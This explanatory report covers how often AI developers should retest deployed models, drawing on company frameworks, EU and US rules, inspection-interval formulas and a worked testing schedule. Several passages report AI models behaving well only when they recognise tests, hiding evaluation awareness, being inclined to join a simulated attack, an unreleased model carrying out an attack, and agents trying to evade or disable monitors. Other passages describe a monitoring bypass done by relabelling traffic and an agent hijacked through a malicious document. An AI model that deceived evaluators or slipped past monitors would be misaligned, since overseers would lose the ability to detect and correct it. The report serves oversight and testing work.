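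By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, covering risk assessment, incident response and reports on its models.

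In the same weeks, OpenAI evaluated its Astra model in response to new evidence rather than on a set schedule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

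OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so even a strict rule on retesting released models would not have applied to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore starts with research, where the company contains models in isolated environments. It next covers internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring, and then public release. The attack on Hugging Face, carried out mostly by an unreleased model, had shown why the stages before release matter.

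### Google DeepMind and companies that name an interval

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version gave no such numbers. In it, the company promised to test its most powerful models regularly, and more often if the rate of progress suggested that the safety buffer was no longer adequate.

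*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study, gave Google DeepMind's policy 10% for evaluation frequency because the company had not defined the buffer or set a frequency. The score measures only the commitments in the policy, so the company might test often and still score badly. But if it stopped testing often, outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to.

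Other companies do set an interval. Naver, a South Korean internet company, committed in 2024 to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Microsoft has committed to re-evaluate at least every six months, a schedule that does not depend on measuring performance.

### The release of GPT-4.1

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without the safety report, or system card, that usually accompanied its new models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI later said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which the company had already assessed.

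This argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If thorough tests show that a stronger model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker one with the same tools probably can't either.

Critics were concerned about how much the public could know about GPT-4.1 and about how the model behaved. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing safety tests. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, reported that it gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's could not have ruled out this problem.

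In May 2025, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new website that compares its models, so the missing report does not show that the company skipped the tests. But customers had already been using the model for a month, and during that time they could not tell whether OpenAI had left it untested or had tested it without publishing the results.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. It does not specify how often they must test. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

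Measure 1.2 of that chapter requires lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points the developer chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or affordances (a model's tools, permissions and other means of acting).

The Code sets no values for these trigger points. A developer has to choose its own, describe them in its safety framework and justify them. One company could test every month and another every six months, if each can defend its choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. This is flexible enough to suit both a chatbot and a fleet of agents, but a developer can keep a weak trigger unless the AI Office examines the justification closely.

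A full assessment is compulsory before a model first goes on the market. The developer must repeat it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the developer itself had said would undermine its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
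- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence casts doubt on the earlier evaluations, or testing methods have improved materially.

The list covers changes in the system, its use, and the outside world. Because of the last item, better elicitation can require a full assessment of a model that has not changed.

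If the developer plans a change that undermines its case, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it only has to act within a reasonable time. An assistant that gains the power to make payments would clearly need attention under this rule, but the accidental return of Grok's old instructions would have been harder to catch.

### Six-monthly reports and their exemptions

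The Code also requires an updated Model Report, the developer's written case for a model's safety, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. There are three exemptions. A developer need not send an update if:

1. the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances have not changed since the last report;
2. it will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
3. the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

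The first exemption removes the calendar limit for unchanged models, where the limit would be most useful. The developer must still act if it has reasonable grounds to think its case has weakened, but it may have no such grounds until it tests the model again. A developer therefore has good reason to include a lighter-touch, time-based trigger in its framework, which would close this gap.

The second exemption avoids a report that would soon be out of date. It makes less sense if the old model stays on sale after the new one appears, because people can keep using it.

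For the third exemption, the reference model must normally have been through the full process, with its risks judged acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer also needs to know enough about it to make a proper comparison. The other model is then similarly safe or safer with respect to a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm.
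- It scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

This is stricter than comparing capabilities alone. A distilled model might easily meet the benchmark condition, but it would fail the last condition if the developer knew that its refusals were weaker. Because that condition depends on what the developer knows, a developer that has not tested the smaller model's refusals may truthfully say it knows of no difference. It should therefore run the same safeguard tests on both models before relying on the exemption.

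### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model can also take on legal duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

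Few companies will come near this level, since fine-tuning usually takes far less computation. The threshold protects small businesses from duties designed for the largest developers, but companies below it still have good reason to repeat the safeguard tests.

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medicine, need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment is the formal check that a system meets the law. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The rule depends on the effect of a change, so an edit that takes little work can qualify.

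### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

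Large developers must also review that framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose, they send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, developers decide how much testing to do, and a company that had made no new assessment would have little to summarise.

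SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer voluntarily promises in its framework to test every 90 days, missing a test could break the law. Outsiders therefore have a way to enforce a clear schedule, which gives companies a reason not to write one. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance documents, so an interval in the policy does not automatically become a legal duty.

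New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely. Both laws require developers to review their frameworks yearly and report on new and substantially modified models, but neither sets an interval for repeating safety tests on an unchanged model.

### Laws that count users

Some laws take account of how many people use a service. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists criteria that the European Commission can use to decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. If the Commission designates a model, the duty to evaluate applies even if the model was trained with less than the 10²⁵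 operations at which the Act normally presumes systemic risk.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine as very large if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The company must then assess the service's systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. It must also assess those risks before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them.

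This last duty can apply to an AI model that is part of a larger service. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, which had been used to create sexualised images of real people. The Commission is examining, among other issues, whether X should have assessed Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found that X broke the law.

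In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a lower threshold in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users. The draft would have required providers to carry out a security assessment when they launched such a service, changed it significantly through new technology, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules may differ.

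Thresholds like these are more useful for deciding when a service is important enough to regulate than for deciding when to test it again. A platform that grows from 44 million to 46 million EU users takes on new duties although its risk has hardly changed. If it then grows to 400 million, no further threshold requires an assessment beyond the yearly one.

### The triggers side by side

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company has been revising.

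| Who | Kind of trigger | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Time | Every 3–6 months | Risk Report |
| Anthropic | Capability | Public release of a significantly more capable model | Published risk analysis |
| Anthropic | Capability or behaviour | Internal model found to pose significantly greater risks | Published risk analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI | Capability or event | New frontier model, unexpectedly large gain, or major change in deployment conditions | Capability evaluation |
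| Google DeepMind | Capability | No fixed value; more often if the safety buffer is inadequate | Capability evaluation |
| Microsoft | Time | At least every 6 months | Re-evaluation |
| Naver | Time or capability | Every 3 months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Risk assessment |
| EU Code | Time, compute, access or affordances | Chosen and justified by the developer | Lighter-touch evaluation |
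| EU Code | Event | Case for accepting the risk materially undermined | Full assessment and updated Model Report |
| EU Code | Time | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions | Updated Model Report |
| California's SB 53 | Event | New or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report |
| California's SB 53 | Time | Every year | Review of the safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Time or event | Every year; new or substantially modified model | Framework review; transparency report |
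| AI Act, Annex XIII | Use | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Possible designation, then a duty to evaluate |
| Digital Services Act | Use | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then designation | Yearly risk assessment and audit |

None of these rules requires a developer to test again after a set number of queries or agent actions. The EU Code comes closest, since a developer could choose such a number as one of its trigger points.

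## Combining the triggers into a testing schedule

Testing takes money and staff time, but a problem can go on doing harm if nobody tests for it. Engineers face the same trade-off with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as standby generators. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the best inspection policy as the one that minimises the combined expected cost of inspections and downtime. A developer can use the same method to set the interval between safety tests.

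### The interval that costs least

Suppose each test costs C, unnoticed material changes arise at an average rate of λ a month, and each change does harm worth D a month until a test finds it. If the developer tests every T months, testing costs C/T a month. A change can arise at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 months. The total monthly cost is therefore

C/T + λDT/2

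A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + λD/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(λD))

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same result for machinery.

If a test costs $200,000, a material change arises once every four months on average (λ = 0.25), and each does $1 million of harm a month, the best interval between tests is √1.6 months, or about 1.3 months.

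| Interval | Testing cost per month | Expected harm per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (0.5 months) | $400,000 | $62,500 | $462,500 |
| 1 month | $200,000 | $125,000 | $325,000 |
| 1.3 months | $154,000 | $162,000 | $316,000 |
| 3 months | $67,000 | $375,000 | $442,000 |
| 6 months | $33,000 | $750,000 | $783,000 |

The formula is an approximation. The chapter's exact condition, which counts costs only until inspectors find the first failure, is e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λC/D. With these figures it gives 1.2 months.

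A developer will rarely know λ or D accurately, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. A developer whose estimate of D is four times too high will test twice as often as it should, but the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum.

The rate of change can also vary. The chapter shows that inspection frequency should then vary in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. If material changes become four times as common during a busy period of updates, the developer should test about twice as often until that period ends.

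### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a test finds every material change, that the result arrives at once, and that the developer can then stop the harm immediately. If the developer needs w months to get a result and act on it, expected monthly harm rises by λDw, however often it tests. In the example, a one-month delay adds $250,000 a month, so getting results faster could save more than testing more often.

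Tests also miss things. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and make mistakes. In a simpler case, each test has an independent probability s of finding a change, and the best interval is

T = √(C/(λD(1/s − 1/2)))

If a test finds half of all changes, the best interval in the example falls from 1.3 months to about 0.7. Testing more often helps only if a second test has a new chance of finding what the first one missed, which is never true of a test aimed at the wrong behaviour.

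Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily until someone stops it. If an update enables a user to make a dangerous pathogen, most of the harm may come from one event, and finding the flaw the following week will not undo it. Setting D very high doesn't help, because at $1 trillion a month the best interval is under an hour, far less than a serious test takes.

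The textbook has another method for standby generators, where a failure during a power cut could be disastrous. The method is to use the longest test interval that keeps the probability of a generator being broken when the power fails below a set limit. For an AI system, the chance that an unnoticed change is present at a random moment is about λT/2. With λ at 0.25, keeping this chance below 1% would require a test every 2.4 days. At the cheapest interval of 1.3 months, the chance is about 14%.

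Few developers could run a thorough test every 2.4 days. For catastrophic risks, developers have to reduce λ by testing updates before release and use safeguards that still work if a test misses something.

### Choosing what to count

The same formula can help a developer choose between counting months and counting queries. The results below are derived from the formula and are not a published finding.

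Let v be the number of queries a month. Material changes may come with time, such as new attack methods, or with traffic, such as jailbreaks that users find by trying many prompts. Harm may also depend on time or traffic. Bad medical advice does more harm when more people receive it, while a leaked password can do the same damage each month however many customers use the service.

If changes arrive with time but each query does harm worth d after a change, then D = dv and

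T = √(2C/(λdv))

The number of queries between tests is v times T, or √(2Cv/(λd)). If traffic quadruples, the best interval halves in months but doubles in queries. In the earlier example, with $0.10 of harm per query and 10 million queries a month, the best interval is 1.3 months, or about 12.6 million queries. At 40 million queries a month, it is about 0.63 months, or 25 million queries.

If the rate of material changes is also proportional to traffic, then λ = kv, where k is the number of material changes per query. The best number of queries between tests is then √(2C/(kd)), which doesn't depend on traffic.

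| Changes arrive with | Harm grows with | Best interval in months if traffic quadruples | Best interval in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time | Unchanged | Four times as many |
| Time | Traffic | Half as long | Twice as many |
| Traffic | Time | Half as long | Twice as many |
| Traffic | Traffic | A quarter as long | Unchanged |

A fixed calendar interval is best in the first row, and a fixed query count is best in the last row. In the middle rows, the best interval and the best query count both change as traffic grows, so the developer has to recalculate the interval periodically. For an agent, v should be the number of actions.

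Changes introduced by the developer's own updates need a different rule, because extra testing between updates can't detect what the next update will change. If an update has probability q of being materially worse, would then do harm D per month, and the next scheduled test is m months away, releasing it untested does expected harm of qDm. With a 25% probability, harm of $1 million a month and a one-month wait, the expected harm is $250,000, so a $200,000 test is worth running before release. If the probability is 2%, the expected harm is $20,000, and only a test costing less than that is worthwhile.

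### How late a warning can come

The inspection formula gives the delay between a change and the next test. A second delay can arise when successive models pass a dangerous threshold and the tests don't detect it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this second delay.

They place all dangers on one scale of severity and give each point on it a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect an AI system that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. False positives are impossible in this model, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If sensitivity has a constant value k, the chance that evaluators have missed a threshold y* when the true level is y is

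e^(−k(y − y*))

The average shortfall in the estimate settles at about 1/k levels.

In the simulations, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per step. Bova and colleagues compare a stronger set of tests with a weaker one that has a quarter of its sensitivity. They then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators running out of money to build harder tests. The average delay counts only the cases in which the tests eventually detect that the threshold has been crossed.

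| Tests | Average delay in steps | Chance of missing the crossing entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, across the whole scale | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Weaker, across the whole scale | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Stronger, up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Weaker, up to level 6 | 1.27 | 40% |

Limiting the weaker tests to level 6 makes them worse but shortens the average delay, because crossings that were detected late are now missed, and misses don't count towards the average. A developer that reports only how quickly it detected past crossings could therefore appear to be improving while missing more of them.

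Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a steady budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. When they put nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, the delay grew by about one step and evaluators badly underestimated danger on the way to the threshold. When evaluators instead tested only close to their current estimate, errors built up over time.

They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit the model to real evaluations, because nobody has a good way to measure test sensitivity. A step is a unit of AI progress, so it does not translate directly into months. If successive models rose one level every four months, a delay of 1.5 steps would be six months. By comparison, under the 1.3-month schedule, the average time between a change and the next test is only about 19 days. A developer with insensitive tests would gain more from improving them than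 from running them more often.

### Cheap tests often, expensive tests rarely

The best interval between tests grows with the square root of the cost per test, so a test that costs a hundredth as much should run about ten times as often, other things being equal. This gives an economic reason for tiered testing. The EU Code also uses tiers, with lighter-touch evaluations and full assessments.

The earlier example could also include a $2,000 automated test that always finds 70% of the material changes and never finds the other 30%. The formula then gives an interval of about 4.6 days for the automated test and 2.3 months for the $200,000 full assessment, which only has to find the remaining changes. Testing and harm together cost about $200,000 a month, compared with $316,000 for full assessments alone. Even if every change the automated test found led to an extra full assessment, the total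 would be about $235,000 a month.

Inexpensive automated tests don't help if they find only changes that would have done little harm. The developer should occasionally run a full assessment even when these tests have found nothing, to learn what they miss.

A tiered schedule can combine several kinds of trigger. The developer runs automated tests on every update, and a larger test if a counter reaches its limit or the system has drifted too far from the last fully assessed version. A full assessment follows at a calendar limit, or earlier if a major change requires one. The developer responds to whichever trigger comes first.

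*R-BED* applies the same principle to evidence, which needs review when it expires or when something it depends on changes. The framework sorts the ways a system could do harm into four priority levels, based on factors such as the severity of the harm and the strength of the safeguards, and suggests default schedules for each level.

| Priority | Check of automatic signals | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest permission to operate |
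|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Nobody has tested whether these intervals reduce harm. The framework's method for deciding which tests to repeat may be more useful than the intervals. Each result comes with a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A major model update invalidates a result that depends critically on the model, but a test of a payment limit enforced by separate software remains valid. If nobody has listed a result's dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

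*R-BED* leaves each organisation to set its own limit on the combined effect of many small patches. Comparing each patched version with the last fully assessed version can close this gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds the same gap in the rules for systems that companies use internally.

Triggers can also fall close together. If a developer expects to reach a query limit a week after a full assessment begins, it can include the testing that limit requires in the assessment. It should not postpone an earlier test to combine it with a later one, because that would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

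### False alarms

More tests also produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent automated tests on each update, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With monthly updates, this would happen about eight times a year. If each time led to a $200,000 assessment, the developer would spend about $1.5 million a year investigating false alarms, and staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

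Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% would reduce the overall rate to about 5%, but the tests would then miss more small changes. The developer could also repeat a failed test on new prompts and follow up only if it fails again. If each run has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%. But a test that detects a real problem 80% of the time would detect it twice only 64% of the time.

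A better response is to follow an alarm with a larger test of the same behaviour. If refusals of cybersecurity requests have fallen from 98% to 96% on 200 prompts, the developer can run 5,000 before deciding whether to start a full assessment. It needs to set the limits for this larger test in advance, as with the triggers.

### Who watches the counters

Someone must have access to each counter and the authority to act on it. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe linked the value of monitoring to this access and authority, and warned that AI evaluation already has too few resources to keep up with new risks. If there is more work than the budget covers, *R-BED* recommends funding it in a fixed order of priority, reserving some money for random checks and listing any work left undone. A manager then can't quietly lower the priority of an overdue test.

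A product team has a reason to overlook an alarm that would delay its launch, so outside evaluators can help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitored Anthropic's internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so it bypassed monitoring completely. A retesting trigger based on the number of monitored actions would have missed that activity too.

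Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They regard periodic visits as a temporary substitute for continuous assessment. Evaluators can also arrive unannounced, which gives a company less chance to tidy up its records. Such access risks exposing trade secrets and takes staff time to supervise. Staff may also move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't see them.

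### Whether an update waits for its results

Developers can wait for automated tests that take a few hours before releasing any update, because such a short delay does little harm. Waiting for longer tests is harder to justify for minor changes. Suppose a larger test takes a week and an update has a 25% chance of a flaw that does $1 million of harm a month. Releasing the update immediately would cause about $58,000 in expected harm before the test finished. Releasing it to 1% of users during the test would reduce this to about $580, if harm is proportional to use. Even a 1% release is too risky if one malicious user could cause a catastrophe.

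Under *R-BED*, a system can keep operating until a set deadline while someone repeats a test, but nobody may use the old result to justify giving the system more authority. A developer could apply this rule to updates by releasing a minor wording change while the larger test runs, but holding back a new payment tool until the test is complete.

Urgent fixes are an exception. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, delaying a new filter for a week leaves the weakness open. The developer can run the automated tests, release the filter and finish the larger test afterwards. It needs to keep the previous version ready, since early results help only if it can withdraw a bad update quickly.

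### Why repeated tests lose value

A test tends to provide less information each time a developer reuses it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that models can score well because test questions appeared in their training data. A model can also pass without behaving safely if the questions are predictable or if answers are left in the test environment. Anthropic recommends new and varied questions.

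A developer can check whether test questions have leaked by comparing the model's answers to old questions with its answers to new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the old questions and 8% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old test. The developer should use the 8% figure and retire the old questions.

Even without a leak, developers can gradually tune a system to the test by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. If ten versions all fail on 5% of requests, the best scorer on a test of 1,000 prompts will typically appear, by chance, to fail on about 3.9%. A company that chose this version would report that the failure rate had fallen by about a fifth, although nothing had improved. Retesting the chosen version on prompts that weren't used to select it removes this bias.

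Saturated tests also lose value. In the model by Bova and colleagues, repeating tests below the level of danger already found adds no information, so a schedule has to include harder tests as well as dates for repeating the existing ones.

Anthropic's paper also recommends longer conversations in which a second AI model plays the user and responds to each answer. Each conversation can develop differently, so the tested model benefits less from having learned a fixed list of questions. But the variation makes two versions of the model harder to compare, so the developer needs more conversations to tell a real change from chance.

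#### Models that recognise tests

Repeated tests can make a system appear to improve when it has not. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, although the rate in real use is still 1%.

There is evidence that models can become more likely to recognize evaluations as training progresses. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 study of OpenAI's o3 (released in 2025) by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. During training meant to improve o3's capabilities, how often its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A later fall in this rate would not necessarily be reassuring, because models can learn to leave such thoughts out of their written reasoning.

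Charnock and colleagues report a more recent case involving Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model from Anthropic. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may not have included a similar situation. In either case, running the same tests more often would probably not have revealed the problem.

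Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also look for such behaviour by testing versions saved partway through training, when a tendency may still be visible, and by checking large numbers of real transcripts after release. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable them. Developers need to replace realistic tests like these regularly too, because a future model may learn to recognise them.

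### A worked schedule

A hypothetical company launches an office assistant on 1 January after a full assessment. The assistant handles 10 million queries in January and 40 million in August. The company updates it on the first of each month and plans to add an agent mode in June that can edit files and send email.

A full assessment costs $200,000 and takes about a month. The company estimates that its automated tests miss 0.075 material changes a month and that each missed change does $0.03 of harm per query. At 10 million queries a month, a missed change does $300,000 of harm a month and the formula gives an interval of 4.2 months, so the company sets a limit of four months between full assessments. At 40 million queries a month, the formula gives 2.1 months. The company expects to reach that level in August, so it uses a two-month limit from June.

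It adopts these rules before launch:

| Trigger | Test | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| Any update | Automated tests and a measurement of drift from the last fully assessed version | The update |
| Drift above 3%, or a dangerous-capability score up by more than 5 points | Larger test of the affected behaviour | The update |
| 10 million total queries, then each doubling | New forecast from recent traffic and a new decision on the risk | Nothing, unless the forecast is too high |
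| The 99.9th percentile of tokens per task reaches half the tested budget | Capability tests with a larger budget | Any increase in the limit users have |
| New tool or permission | Full assessment | The new feature |
| New jailbreak or serious incident | Safeguard test the same day | The affected feature, if the attack works |
| Four months since the last full assessment, or two from June | Full assessment | Later updates, if the assessment is overdue |

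The query count includes queries to earlier versions because the company limits the total number of harmful events. The company does not treat the clean record of those versions as proof that the current version is safe. An employee outside the product team checks the counters each day, and overdue tests are referred to the company's safety committee.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 10 million queries | The forecast stays within the limit. |
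| 1 February | Update, with drift of 0.8% | The company releases it the same day. |
| 24 February | 20 million queries | New traffic includes more coding requests, so testers add some to the automated tests. |
| 1 March | Update, with drift of 3.4% | A larger test finds weaker refusals of cybersecurity requests. The company corrects them and releases the update on 8 March, with drift of 2.1%. |
| 1 April | Update, with drift of 2.6% | The company releases it and begins a full assessment, due by 30 April. |
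| 5 April | 40 million queries | The team includes the new forecast in the full assessment. |
| 30 April | Full assessment ends | The April version becomes the new baseline. |
| 1 May | Update, with drift of 0.6% | The company releases it and begins a full assessment of the planned June version with agent mode. |
| 1 June | Agent mode launches | The assessment found that a malicious document could make the agent send email. The company first added a confirmation step and tested it. |
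| 3 June | 80 million queries | The forecast now counts agent actions as well as queries. |
| 20 June | The 99.9th percentile reaches 25 million tokens per task, half the tested budget | Testers repeat the capability tests with 100 million tokens. |
| 1 July | Update, with drift of 1.1% | The company releases it and begins the full assessment due by 31 July. |
| 12 July | A researcher publishes a jailbreak | A test confirms that it works on agent mode. The company pauses the mode for two days, adds a filter and repeats the safeguard tests already under way. |
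| 31 July | Full assessment ends | The July version, including the new filter, becomes the baseline. |
| 1 August | Update, with drift of 0.9% | The company releases it the same day. |
| 16 August | 160 million queries | The forecast approaches the limit, so the company tightens the safeguards on the riskiest requests. |

No single trigger would have been enough. With only the four-month limit, the March update could have gone live with weaker refusals and handled about 33 million queries before the assessment ended on 30 April. The query count would have prompted a review on 5 April, after about 18 million queries. But neither the monthly updates nor the query count would have revealed in June that some users were nearing the tested token budget.

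The company runs three full assessments after launch, which cost $600,000 in total. Running one for each of the seven monthly updates would have cost $1.4 million and delayed every release by about a month. The savings depend on the automated tests, and the company could lose those savings if it stopped renewing the test questions.

If traffic then stays at 40 million queries a month, the next doubling will come in mid-December. Before that, the two-month limit will require full assessments by the end of September and the end of November, even if the company stops updating the assistant.
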